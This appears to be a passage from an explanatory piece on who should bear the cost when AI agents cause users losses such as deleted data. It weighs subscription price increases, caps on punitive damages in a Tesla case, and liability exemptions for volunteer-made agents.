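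Covering ordinary losses would raise prices, but perhaps not by much. If an agent's maker paid each novice's full expected loss of $10 and another $10 in legal costs, a $240 annual subscription would rise by $20, or about 8%. With the recovery folder, it would rise by about $1. Everyone would pay the same increase, so people who keep backups would subsidise people who don't. Losing a database could cost a large business customer far more than $1,000, which is a good reason to let companies and makers divide that risk by contract.

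Unpredictable awards threaten new features more than paying for actual losses does. Punitive damages make up $200 million, or 82%, of what Tesla owes. Capping them at three times Tesla's share of the compensation would cut them to about $128 million. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, argues that such a cap would weaken one of the few ways to make a company pay for overselling its technology. It also notes that a judge had sanctioned Tesla for withholding crash data.

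Access is a more serious concern for agents that a small company or a group of volunteers gives away. A large maker can spread the cost of a lost photo collection over millions of subscriptions, but a volunteer can't, and might stop publishing the software. Exempting non-commercial projects from liability keeps them available, but a novice who switches to one to escape a paid product's restrictions may have no company to claim against if the agent causes harm.
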